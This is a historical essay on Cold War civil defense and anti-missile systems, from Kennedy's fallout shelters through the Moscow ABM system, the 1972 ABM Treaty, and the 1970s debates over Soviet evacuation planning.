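A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with radioactive debris from the bomb and comes down over the following hours and days, often far away. Thick walls and packed earth block much of the radiation. Two days after the explosion, the radiation is also only about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour. Someone downwind may therefore survive by staying in a suitable basement with enough food and water. The government assumed that two weeks or less would be enough, though many scientists thought one to three months was more realistic.

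Blast and fire are much harder to survive than fallout. A pressure wave of about five pounds per square inch can destroy an ordinary wooden house, and a shelter in the basement may be crushed, burned or starved of oxygen. *Time* reported that a 50-megaton bomb could set fire to wooden houses as far as 60 miles away. Kennedy admitted this limitation in both speeches, and in July he promised to save only families not hit by the blast and fire.

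Five days before the Berlin speech, Kennedy had heard a secret briefing on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reports the briefing's estimates that 48 to 71 million Americans would be killed outright and that dangerous fallout would cover 45 to 71 percent of homes. Shelters might have saved many people in the fallout areas, but few of those killed outright. McNamara later suggested that killing 55 million people would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. The outright American deaths alone would have roughly matched that number, so by his standard the Soviet Union could have deterred the United States even if every American beyond the reach of blast and fire had a perfect shelter.

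This comparison assumes that the Soviet Union strikes first with all its weapons. Critics were more concerned with an American first strike, after which far fewer Soviet weapons would remain. Some American officials did consider striking first. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a National Security Council meeting in July 1961 and argued that some Air Force and CIA leaders expected the United States to have enough missiles for a successful first strike by late 1963. Kennedy apparently heard the estimates of American deaths at the same meeting, and the two publications disagree on whether the subject was an American attack or a Soviet one. Clearer evidence comes from that September, when *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a top-secret memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser, argued that the existing war plan might not suit the Berlin crisis because it was "essentially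 a second-strike plan".

Fallout shelters, however, would have protected Americans poorly even against a weakened retaliation. A Soviet commander who wanted to punish the United States could explode his remaining weapons high above cities, where they would cause great damage by blast and fire but produce little fallout nearby. Shelters are most useful when an enemy attacks missile silos, because destroying a silo requires an explosion close to the ground, which spreads fallout over the surrounding country. They therefore gave Americans more protection from a Soviet attack on U.S. forces than from retaliation against cities. This considerably weakens the charge that shelters were provocative, though a Soviet planner could still worry that any program that saved American lives would make a president slightly less cautious.

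He could also worry that the program would grow. Kennedy said in May 1961 that spending would increase sharply in later years, and the House committee regarded the program as only a beginning. A Soviet forecast of a much larger program, perhaps with blast protection, would have been reasonable then, but much less so by the end of 1963.

### What Soviet leaders said

Soviet media paid little attention to American civil defense until the middle of 1961, then began to discuss it constantly, often in broadcasts for foreign listeners. The CIA's *Soviet Reaction to the US Civil Defense Program* (1962), a secret brief, listed the main Soviet claims, which were that shelters prepared Americans to accept an inevitable nuclear war, gave the government an excuse for larger defense budgets, enriched corporations and showed aggressive intent. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defense minister, called shelters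 "coffins and tombs prepared in advance". Khrushchev's wife told American peace marchers that the Soviet Union was building no shelters because it was not preparing for war.

The Soviet Union had been building shelters since about 1950. In his lecture *The Soviet Civil Defense Program*, RAND analyst Goure (1962) reported seeing them in all nine cities he visited in 1960. Permanent shelters were public, with priority for industrial workers, officials and Party members. Many were in the basements of apartment and public buildings and were designed to withstand 10 to 100 pounds per square inch, while a few for the elite could withstand more than 300. Training had been compulsory for adults since 1955. Goure cited a tentative estimate that the whole program cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, several times what Kennedy had asked for in July 1961.

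Later archival research supports the main point. The historian Edward Geist summarized his findings on Soviet shelters from 1953 to 1962 in *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense* (2012), a post on the blog sovietologist. He found that the Soviet Union had a significant number of shelters, which took most of its civil defense budget but could not have protected the population from an all-out American attack.

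Soviet spokesmen argued that shelters prove a government is planning aggression, but the Soviet Union had begun its own shelter program a decade earlier. The CIA thought this contradiction helped explain why the Soviets denied having such a program. Soviet spokesmen also had trouble explaining why shelters they called useless should be a threat. The CIA judged that they stressed the uselessness mainly to turn Americans against Kennedy's program.

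Some of the Soviet alarm may have been sincere. The same brief argued that Moscow would prefer a weak American program, since this would limit American bargaining power and make an American attack somewhat less likely. An American official who was in the Soviet Union in late 1961 also noticed some anxiety about the shelters among people there. But the CIA's analysts inferred the Soviet motive from the situation and cited no private Soviet discussion.

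Soviet descriptions changed as the American program faltered. In 1964 General Tolstikov, a leading spokesman on civil defense, sounded more contemptuous than frightened. He still wrote that the program supported "aggressive, piratical" policies, and he treated its transfer to the Pentagon as a sign of militarization. But the CIA's *The USSR Sees a Crisis in US Civil Defense* (1964) reports that he also called the shelter program a bluff and thought it would save very few people.

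### Whether the shelters changed Soviet policy

The Soviet Union strengthened its civil defense at about the same time. In December 1961, the paramilitary society that trained the population called for more intensive training in the coming year. *Soviet Civil Defense Revisited, 1966-1969* (Goure, 1969) also dates an upgrade of the program to 1961. The Berlin crisis gave both governments the same reason to prepare for war, so the Soviet measures were not necessarily a response to Kennedy. Khrushchev had announced a larger military budget before Kennedy's July speech. In October, Malinovsky told a Party congress that the present danger of war meant the country had to prepare the whole people to withstand an aggressor.

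Soviet planners also did not simply copy the Americans. Goure saw signs in 1962 that they might stop building basement shelters in apartment houses and rely more on evacuation. His later study found that the Soviet program grew in scope and intensity from 1966, more than two years after Thomas's subcommittee had cut the American one. If American shelters had been driving the Soviet program, it should have slowed after that cut.

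Geist's *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), a history based on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, relates each country's civil defense to its own political and cultural preoccupations. CISAC's *Armageddon Insurance*, a notice for Geist's talk at Stanford University, attributes both superpowers' nuclear policies to struggles between institutions pursuing their own interests. These mainly domestic explanations give American shelters a smaller role in Soviet policy, but they do not rule out some influence on Soviet thinking about Berlin or about how many missiles to build. The CIA briefs and Goure's studies identify no Soviet decision that resulted from the American shelters, but they relied largely on public statements by Soviet officials and newspapers, so they could easily have missed one.

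## Anti-missile systems and the treaty that limited them, 1962–1974

The anti-missile system around Moscow changed American and British war plans, and declassified documents give some of the numbers. American fallout shelters, by contrast, may never have changed Soviet forces. Meanwhile, the United States planned its own system, first to protect cities and later missile silos, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to keep both sides' systems small.

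### The interceptors around Moscow

In July 1962 Khrushchev boasted to visiting American editors that a Soviet missile could hit a fly in outer space. Soviet engineers had shot down a ballistic missile in a test the year before, ahead of the Americans, and were beginning to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. *The Protection Paradox* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2004) describes 64 launchers in a half-circle facing northwest, about 85 miles from the city center. The interceptor, which Americans called Galosh, had a range of 300 kilometers. It carried a nuclear warhead of two to three megatons, so it only had to explode near its target.

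The system entered limited service in November 1967, and the last launchers became operational in early 1970. Its designers had wanted it to stop as many as eight warheads at once, but by 1968 the requirement had shrunk to a single warhead or a single strike. The early-warning radars were almost undefended, and nuclear explosions in the air could blind them. The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union would have a system worth deploying against American missiles in the foreseeable future.

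American planners worried that the Moscow system's interceptors, which appeared to defend only the city, might also protect part of the Soviet missile force. American missiles aimed at Soviet silos farther south and east would have flown over Moscow.

A second network, named after the Estonian city of Tallinn, also worried them. By 1968 it had nearly 30 working launch complexes across the northwest of the country and around Leningrad, with about as many under construction. The US Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it had a significant ability to stop missiles. The CIA and the Navy thought it probably had little or none, and only six complexes were close enough to the early-warning radars to possibly have an anti-missile role. But the CIA could not rule out such a role, and planners could not wait to be sure because American weapons took many years to build.

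### Kosygin and McNamara

In early 1964 American officials began suggesting that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up anti-missile systems. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev recalls in his memoir, *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023), that some of his colleagues already agreed. His superior, Kirill Novikov, thought that nobody could build an effective defense for the whole country, and that trying would provoke the Americans into adding offensive weapons. When the Foreign Ministry asked the leadership to review the subject, Aleksandr Shchukin, a leading advocate of the Soviet system, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked sarcastically how one could forbid defense. In March 1966 the Soviet ambassador in Washington nevertheless raised the possibility of limiting offensive and defensive weapons together. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency,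 showed little enthusiasm.

Timerbaev wrote some forty years later, and he describes the United States as having multiple-warhead missiles before it had deployed any. But other evidence supports his claim that there was a Soviet debate. In an August 1967 letter published by the National Security Archive (1967), an American reported that a Soviet diplomat had complained that it was hard to argue with opponents of an agreement, because they could make technical claims that a diplomat could not dispute. The American took this as a reference to the Soviet military.

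Soviet leaders did not express these doubts. The CIA's secret February 1967 study *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* found that they had consistently given the impression, in public and in private, that they were committed to deployment. The same month, Premier Alexei Kosygin told reporters in London that defensive systems prevent people's annihilation and do not cause arms races. Six days later, according to a press report in the CIA Reading Room, the party newspaper Pravda softened his remarks, reporting that he had said Moscow was ready to discuss averting a new race in both offensive and defensive weapons.

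Kosygin spoke more fully to Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown. The Americans learned of the conversation from a British record, and the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) reproduces an official's notes on it. Kosygin called the American case against defenses "obscurantism and misanthropy", because it seemed to rest on offensive weapons costing less. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said he fully understood the view that one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offense, but objected that if both sides gave up defenses, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. If every country perfected its defenses, he argued, nuclear war would be neutralized.

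Kosygin met President Johnson that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson had delayed approving a full American system in the hope of negotiations, and he repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. McNamara argued for limits over lunch. In popular accounts, Kosygin angrily replies that defense is moral and offense immoral. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary of the exchanges on missiles, records no such outburst. According to the summary, Kosygin was "still shocked" that McNamara had compared the costs of offense and defense in a speech, and he could not see what mankind would gain from a ban on defenses alone. He said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans considered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara answered that he had meant both all along.

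The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the Soviet leaders as baffled and suggests that they had probably never heard a detailed account of how offense and defense interact. This is hard to believe of Kosygin, who, according to the London record, had stated McNamara's argument accurately four months earlier. He disagreed with it, and he also had practical reasons to put off talks. He told Johnson that they should discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first, and his government was already building its system while the American one was only planned. The setting did not help either, since the lunch ended before McNamara had finished, and the Soviet diplomat quoted in the August letter thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately.

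### A speech against defense that announced one

McNamara opposed a large shield less because of its price than because of how the Soviet Union would respond. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he argued that the shield would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive force. The United States would then be no less likely to be attacked, and an attack would do about as much damage as before.

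In secret discussions, McNamara estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans. He thought that Soviet planners could not accept this and would restore their ability to kill about 80 million Americans even after an American first strike, which would force the United States to expand its shield and its offensive forces in turn. He assumed that Soviet planners shared his own standard of assured destruction and would plan for an American attack, whatever American leaders said about their intentions.

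McNamara made the argument public on September 18, 1967, in the San Francisco speech that defined assured destruction. He called the pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States deployed a heavy ABM system, he said, the Soviet Union would be "strongly motivated" to cancel out the advantage, according to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*. But toward the end of the speech he announced that the United States would build a thin system, costing about $5 billion, against the small missile force that China might have in the 1970s. The government named it Sentinel.

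The case against a large missile shield did not rule out a small one against China. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 but had no missiles able to reach the United States, and a thin system might stop a few primitive ones. Kristensen and his colleagues cite an estimate from the time that 100 interceptors could reduce American deaths from a Chinese attack to "possibly zero" if China fired fewer than 25 missiles. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, had told Johnson in January 1967 that ordinary deterrence was enough against China. Forty large bombs, which 4 percent of the American B-52 fleet could deliver, might kill or injure 150 to 200 million Chinese people.

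Domestic politics explains the decision better than China does. The physicist Richard Garwin, in a paper kept by the Federation of American Scientists, recalled that Johnson expected the Republicans to accuse him in the 1968 election of leaving Americans unprotected. *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (Halperin 2011, first published in 1972) also looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics for an explanation, and calls the San Francisco speech the most puzzling event of all. A State Department history reports that McNamara advised against deployment even though he thought Congress might "crucify" him for it. On this account, a thin system let Johnson say he was building a defense while allowing McNamara to limit its size.

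McNamara warned in the same speech that the system might not stay small. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted his phrase about a "mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons. It also reported that some supporters valued the system mainly as something to trade away. One RAND expert said the system was the card the United States had been missing in its dealings with Moscow.

### Decoys and saturation

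In March 1968 Garwin and another physicist, Hans Bethe, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat such a system. Sentinel was to use two kinds of interceptor. The Spartan would destroy warheads in space, hundreds of miles away, with the X-rays from a large nuclear explosion. The Sprint would intercept any that got through, in the last seconds of their fall.

In space there is no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can shape balloons to look like warheads on radar, or put the warhead inside a balloon too. The attacker can also release clouds of fine wire that reflect radar waves and hide everything inside them. The defender must then shoot at every suspicious object or guess which ones are warheads. If each attacking missile released one warhead and nine convincing balloons, seven missiles would present 70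 targets, more than the 64 launchers around Moscow could engage with one interceptor each. A large explosion in space could destroy several objects at once, but the attacker can spread them out.

An attacker with enough warheads doesn't need decoys, because once the interceptors are used up, every remaining warhead gets through. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere can also blind the defender's radars. They strip electrons from the air over a wide area, and the charged air absorbs or bends radar waves. The defender's own interceptors can have this effect. Garwin and Bethe thought that even China could learn such techniques by the time it had missiles to fire.

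The Sprint avoided part of the problem by waiting until the objects entered the atmosphere, where air resistance slowed the balloons much more than the warheads and radar could tell them apart. By then only a few seconds remained, so a Sprint could protect only a small area around its base. A country with hundreds of towns would have needed many bases.

The same limitation matters much less for missile silos. If an enemy fires one warhead at each of 100 silos and the interceptors stop 30, then 30 missiles survive to retaliate, whereas stopping 30 of 100 warheads fired at one city saves nothing. Concrete silos can also survive explosions that would flatten a town. Time's *The ABM* reported that Bethe, testifying to a Senate subcommittee in 1969, accepted the use of Sprints to guard missile silos but remained critical of the Spartan.

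### From cities to silos

Many Americans who might have welcomed protection from China did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) describes how a scientist named Mack, with colleagues at the University of Washington, learned where the Army planned to put the interceptors by writing to local newspapers and city officials. By early summer 1968 he could show that at least seven of the first ten proposed sites were very close to population centers. Protests spread to several cities that winter.

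President Richard Nixon halted the Sentinel program soon after taking office and replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, which used the same interceptors and radars. Safeguard's first sites would protect fields of Minuteman missiles in North Dakota and Montana. Nixon gave two reasons for moving the defenses away from cities. He said that even the heaviest city defense could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet attack, and that it might look to an opponent like preparation for an offensive strategy. Cold War stability theorists had been making the second argument for a decade.

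By their standards, Safeguard was much less dangerous than a heavy city shield, but a Soviet planner could not be sure that it would continue to defend only silos. The full plan had up to twelve sites, and its Spartan interceptors would have given the whole country some protection against a Chinese attack. The large radars, which take longest to build, would already be in place if the United States later added interceptors. Technical critics also pointed out that each site depended on a few radars that were easier to destroy than the silos. In August 1969 an attempt to stop the program failed in the Senate on a 50–50 vote.

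### What the treaty limited and what it left free

Johnson and Kosygin agreed in the summer of 1968 to negotiate on offensive and defensive weapons together. Supporters of missile defense noted that the Soviet foreign minister announced his government's willingness to negotiate three days after the Senate voted to fund Sentinel. The American program may well have helped bring about the talks, but Moscow had raised the idea of discussing both kinds of weapons together in March 1966. At a meeting in December 1967, Soviet scientists had also proposed an agenda item on reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin", according to a document at the National Security Archive. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until late 1969.

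Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Its main provisions applied equally to both countries.

| Subject | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Territory | No defense of the whole country, and no base for one |
| Permitted sites | One around the capital and one around a field of missile silos |
| Size of a site | A radius of 150 kilometers, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors |
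| Radars | Limits at each site; new early-warning radars only on the country's edge, facing outward |
| Basing | No development, testing or deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems |
| Other missiles and radars | No upgrading of air defenses to stop long-range missiles |

The rules on radars and air defenses addressed the problem that Tallinn had raised. A country could hide interceptors or build them quickly, but large radars took years to build and showed up clearly in satellite photographs. Because the treaty limited these radars, each side would have early warning if the other began preparing a national defense. The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The United States left under this provision in 2002.

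A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced the number of sites each country was allowed from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept the Safeguard site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which defended missiles. The House of Representatives voted to close the American site in October 1975, the month it became fully operational.

The treaty did not restrict civil defense. Either government could have built a blast shelter for every citizen without breaking it, although American officials had recognized in 1967 that a fully effective ABM system would also need more shelters and better air defenses. The treaty also left both sides free to defend against bombers and strengthen their silos. The negotiators limited the kind of city defense that seemed most likely to stop a retaliatory strike. Each side could also count anti-missile systems from space, which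 would have been much harder to do with basements and evacuation plans.

A separate interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive systems. Officials preparing the case for the agreements also had a more practical argument, that the United States was giving up little it would otherwise have had. They expected Safeguard to stay small anyway, since Congress might not pay for more, while the Soviet Union was producing both interceptors and offensive missiles at full speed.

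### How the United States and Britain answered Moscow's system

The American response began before the Moscow interceptors were ready. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) told the Pentagon that the Soviet Union was deploying defenses around its cities, and that the United States was therefore "speeding deployment" of decoys and other penetration aids. This is good evidence of a reaction, because the report described an American program to the American government and linked it directly to the Soviet one. A later top-secret study, *Discussion of U.S. Intelligence Needs on Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)*, called Soviet defenses a "primary influence" on the size and nature of American offensive forces. But the study was arguing for more intelligence on those defenses, which gave it reason to stress their importance.

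The largest change was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which allows one missile to send several warheads to different targets. The Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads, entered service in 1970. The Poseidon submarine missile, which carried an average of ten, followed in 1971. It replaced a Polaris missile whose three warheads could not be aimed separately. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, so one armed with Poseidons could send about 160 warheads against Moscow's 64 anti-missile launchers.

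Military planners also changed their targets. A plan that took effect on January 1, 1968 assigned more than 100 Minutemen, about a tenth of the American land-based missile force, and an undisclosed number of Polaris missiles to attack the Moscow and Tallinn systems. These strikes were meant to clear a path for the rest of the attack. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes the same figure from an official history of the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that operated the Minutemen.

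The documents do not list each missile's target, so Kristensen and his colleagues reconstructed a strike in which 112 Minuteman and six Polaris missiles deliver 130 warheads with a total yield of about 115 megatons. Of these, 64 one-megaton warheads fall on the eight launch sites around Moscow. Soviet planners in the early 1970s similarly expected at least 60 such warheads on the capital. Kristensen and his colleagues calculate that two warheads would probably have destroyed each launch site, and they infer that American planners assigned eight to overwhelm the interceptors. The inference is weaker for the Tallinn system, where the reconstruction puts eight warheads on each complex. A complex usually had three launch sites, so that is only slightly more than two warheads per site.

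The result was bad for people living near the launch sites, who became targets because of a system built to protect them. The effect on the Soviet Union as a whole is harder to judge, because these Minutemen already existed and every one aimed at an interceptor site was unavailable for other targets. The system could barely stop one warhead, but it tied up a tenth of the American land-based missile force.

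Britain had fewer ways to respond. Its four missile submarines each carried 16 Polaris missiles, and sometimes only one submarine was at sea. British governments wanted that one boat to be able to destroy Moscow, so even a poor defense of the city threatened the whole British deterrent. Kristensen and his colleagues date the British decision to develop Chevaline to 1972. This new front end for the missiles combined decoys with warheads that could withstand the radiation from a nuclear-armed interceptor. The project stayed secret until 1980, by which time it had cost about £1 billion. Chevaline entered service in 1982, after the Soviet Union had cut its interceptors from 64 to 32.

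Britain still faced this expense after the treaty. The 100 interceptors allowed at Moscow made little difference to the United States, which had thousands of warheads, but they were more than enough to worry a country with one submarine on patrol. Britain kept Chevaline until the 1990s, and the Moscow system is by far the best explanation for the program.

### Was there an action-reaction arms race?

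MIRV is a less clear case than Chevaline. The political scientist Ted Greenwood found several causes for it in *Making the MIRV* (1975). Engineers already had much of the technology, partly from work on launching several satellites with one rocket. The Air Force wanted to hit more targets, while the Navy cared more about getting through Soviet defenses. McNamara liked being able to add warheads because it helped him refuse requests for more missiles. The Moscow system gave them all a shared justification, and Greenwood did not think any one motive explained the decision. American plans from December 1966 fit his account. Alongside MIRVs and new decoys, they included a single warhead for the Minuteman II with a 90 percent chance of destroying a strongly protected target, compared with 50 percent for the existing warhead. The new warhead was useful for attacking silos and had little to do with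 interceptors.

The continued buildup of MIRVs after 1972 also suggests that they were never mainly a response to defenses. The treaty ensured that the Soviet Union would not build a national shield, but the United States went on installing MIRVs for years. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s, when the only American ABM site was about to close. However, as defenders of the treaty can argue, both sides may have been insuring themselves against its collapse and might have built even more without it.

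The Soviet missile buildup is even weaker evidence that American defenses were provocative. The Soviet Union had a few hundred intercontinental missiles in 1966 and about 1,500 by 1972. Most of the growth came after McNamara's announcement, but the programs responsible were already under way, and the humiliation over Cuba in 1962 gave Soviet leaders enough reason to want more missiles. The limited American defense against China never went into service and can hardly have caused so large an expansion.

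In two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, Wohlstetter attacked the idea of an action-reaction race, in which American officials exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much, and frightened the Soviet Union into building more. He compared the Pentagon's published forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had also fallen for years while Soviet forces grew. This evidence seriously weakened the claim that the two countries kept driving each other's budgets up, but it does not show that governments ignore each other's defenses. The United States spent less overall and still put decoys on its missiles because of the interceptors around Moscow.

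A large defense is easier to justify if the adversary's reaction is not automatic. Donald Brennan, a mathematician and strategist who later popularized the acronym MAD for "mutual assured destruction", argued for one in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969. He thought a government should care more about keeping its own people alive than about being able to kill the other side's. McNamara had treated a Soviet response as practically certain, but Brennan regarded it as a choice that would depend on its cost and on Soviet goals. Soviet leaders had shown that they valued defense. If both countries limited their offensive weapons and spent the money on protection, a nuclear war might kill far fewer people on each side.

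Brennan was right that the outcome McNamara predicted was not inevitable, and his proposal partly resembled what Kosygin had said in London. But it required deep limits on offensive weapons, which neither government was ready to accept, and adding warheads was still much easier than stopping them. Brennan also counted on a Soviet attachment to defense that was already weakening when he wrote.

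## How each superpower read the other's civil defense, 1974–1984

The ABM Treaty left both governments free to build shelters and plan evacuations. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was doing far more of this than the United States, and some Americans concluded that it was preparing to survive and win a nuclear war. A few years later the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to watch Western shelters, hospitals and blood banks for signs of a coming attack. Much of what each government secretly wrote about the other is now public, so the evidence is better here than for Kennedy's shelters.

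### The case for alarm

Goure, who had seen Soviet shelters in 1960, argued in his 1976 book *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* that Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual vulnerability and regarded civil defense as part of fighting a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, described in *Foreign Affairs* that year how such a war might go. The Soviet Union would evacuate its cities during a crisis, then use part of its missile force to destroy most American land-based missiles. The president could still retaliate, but most people would have left the Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough weapons left to destroy American cities in reply. Nitze feared that a president in this position would have to give way. He cited a Soviet civil defense manual's estimate that evacuation and shelter would hold casualties to 3 or 4 percent of the population.

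T. K. Jones, a Boeing engineer who had advised the American arms negotiators, made his own calculations. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, gives his results for an American attack.

| What Soviet city dwellers do first | Share of the Soviet population killed |
| --- | --- |
| Walk away from the cities for a day | 27% |
| Walk for a day and dig simple shelters | 4% |
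| Carry out the full evacuation plan, without fallout protection | 8% |
| Carry out the full plan and build hasty shelters | 2% |

Two percent of the Soviet population was about five million people, far fewer than the country lost in the Second World War. Boeing also tested Soviet manuals' methods for protecting factory machinery from blast and debris, and concluded that these methods could let production restart early.

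In the mid-1970s, a joint committee of the U.S. Congress questioned why Soviet civil defense had become an urgent concern when the Soviet Union had run a substantial program ever since the Second World War. The committee asked whether the program had become worrying only because the United States had adopted a new doctrine of limited nuclear war, and whether Soviet leaders were building shelters because they were willing to fight or because they feared American strength.

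The timing supports the committee's suspicion. The CIA later concluded that the Soviet program had sped up mainly in the late 1960s, several years before the alarm. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet missile force had caught up with the American one, which made the shelters matter more to opponents of further arms control agreements, who were looking for evidence of Soviet intentions.

### What the intelligence agencies found

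In October 1977 Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the White House staff, summarized a secret intelligence study of about 350 pages for Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. His memorandum, the National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977), includes estimates of what 2,200 American weapons aimed at economic targets would do.

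| Soviet time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

Huntington predicted that both "alarmists" and "relaxers" would find support in the study. With a week to prepare, Soviet deaths would be close to T. K. Jones's lowest figures and far below McNamara's standard of 55 million. With two hours, they would be close to that standard. In every case the Soviet economy would break down, because the factories could not be moved, however long the warning.

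According to the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (July 1978), a shorter version of the study, the program was meant to protect leaders first, essential workers second and everyone else third. Strong shelters probably had enough space for about 110,000 leaders and officials. More than 15,000 blast shelters could hold 10 million people at one square meter each, or 20 million at half a square meter. This was only 10 to 20 percent of the population of the larger cities, so most residents would have to evacuate.

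The CIA had no evidence that any large Soviet city had practiced an evacuation by actually moving people. Soviet planners had written about dispersing industry, but ministries kept building new plants next to old ones and adding fuel tanks on empty ground at existing depots. A government that expected to fight and win a nuclear war would hardly have made its industry easier to destroy. The CIA estimated that the three parts of the program it could price cost 400 million rubles in 1976, less than 1 percent of Soviet defense spending. The same activities would have cost about $2 billion in the United States, which looked large next to an American program of under $100 million, but $1.4 billion of the total came from paying the Soviet staff at American rates.

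The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders almost certainly believed civil defense would improve their chances in a war, but that they could not be confident about how much. It did not think the program would embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. The CIA inferred this from what the shelters could do, since nobody in Washington knew how Soviet leaders rated their civil defense. Most of the American intelligence community nevertheless agreed, and the State Department was even less worried.

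### An evacuation gives warning

T. K. Jones's arithmetic was close to the government's. The more important disagreement was about what the United States would do while the Soviets evacuated their cities. The CIA assumed in its calculation that American forces would stay at their everyday level of alert for a week or more and would not aim their weapons at the population. But it acknowledged that a large Soviet evacuation could lead an opponent to put its forces on higher alert.

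In "The Soviet Civil Defense Myth" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1978), the defense writer Fred Kaplan argued that Goure and T. K. Jones had mistaken manuals and speeches for a working system. Evacuating the cities, he argued, would strain Soviet roads and railways, and the countryside would struggle to feed and shelter the evacuees. The Americans would also notice the evacuation and have days to send more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert.

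In the invented example used earlier, an alert raised the number of surviving warheads from 100 to 600. If six times as many warheads arrive, an evacuation has to reduce the deaths from each by more than five-sixths for the attacker to lose fewer people than if it had struck without evacuating. In Huntington's table, two or three days of preparation reduce deaths by about 70 percent, which is not enough, and a week reduces them by nearly 90 percent, which is slightly more than enough. This comparison is rough, because later warheads do less damage than earlier ones, but it suggests that an alert could cancel most of what an evacuation achieved.

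The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reached a similar conclusion in December 1978. According to Atomic Archive, the agency estimated that blast shelters alone might reduce Soviet deaths by a fifth, but that the extra U.S. bombers and submarines on alert in a crisis could offset that reduction. It estimated that evacuation might hold deaths to 25–35 million. Deaths would rise to about 50 million if the United States targeted the evacuees, and to 70–85 million if it also used its reserve weapons and exploded them on the ground to spread fallout.

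These figures are much higher than the CIA's, partly because the arms control agency assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout. That may have been too pessimistic, since ordinary families in American tests built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours with tools and instructions, although frozen or muddy ground would have made this harder. The highest estimates also depend on an American president choosing to target evacuees across the countryside. The CIA did not assume this, and Soviet leaders might not have expected it, but they could not rule it out. T. K. Jones's estimate of 2 percent, meanwhile, depended on everything going right.

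Soviet leaders had other reasons to hesitate before ordering an evacuation. According to the congressional study, an evacuation could make an American attack more likely, an attack during the move could kill more people than one before it, and a long evacuation would disrupt the economy. Soviet leaders might therefore wait until war seemed certain, when it could be too late to evacuate.

Some of the gap between expected Soviet and American losses also had nothing to do with civil defense. The arms control agency calculated fewer Soviet deaths whether people stayed at home or left, and Atomic Archive attributes this mainly to two facts: Soviet weapons were generally larger, and more of the Soviet population lived in the countryside.

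### Crisis relocation and the towns that refused

Huntington expected the intelligence study to affect the debate over strategic arms talks and to create demands for a stronger American program. Carter had already ordered a review of civil defense, and in September 1978 he signed Presidential Directive 41. He wanted a program to help more Americans survive, support deterrence and stability, and make it harder for Moscow to coerce the United States in a crisis. The United States would still rely mainly on nuclear forces for deterrence. Carter's directive was a reaction to outside events, as Atomic Archive says much of American civil defense had been since the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

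The main method was "crisis relocation". Planners identified about 400 areas that a Soviet attack was likely to hit, and proposed moving their roughly 145 million residents to safer "host" communities over several days. This was much cheaper than building blast shelters. It also had a political purpose. Defense officials had said since the mid-1970s that if the Soviet Union emptied its cities in a crisis, a president who could not do the same would be in a weak position.

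In practice, American civil defense could not have done much. The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, written before Carter merged the responsible offices into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979, described a slow American shift from fallout shelters to relocation. Either program would have needed about a year of intensive preparation during a crisis. The American leadership had about half a dozen regional shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 30 pounds per square inch, while all the Soviet leadership shelters could withstand at least 50.

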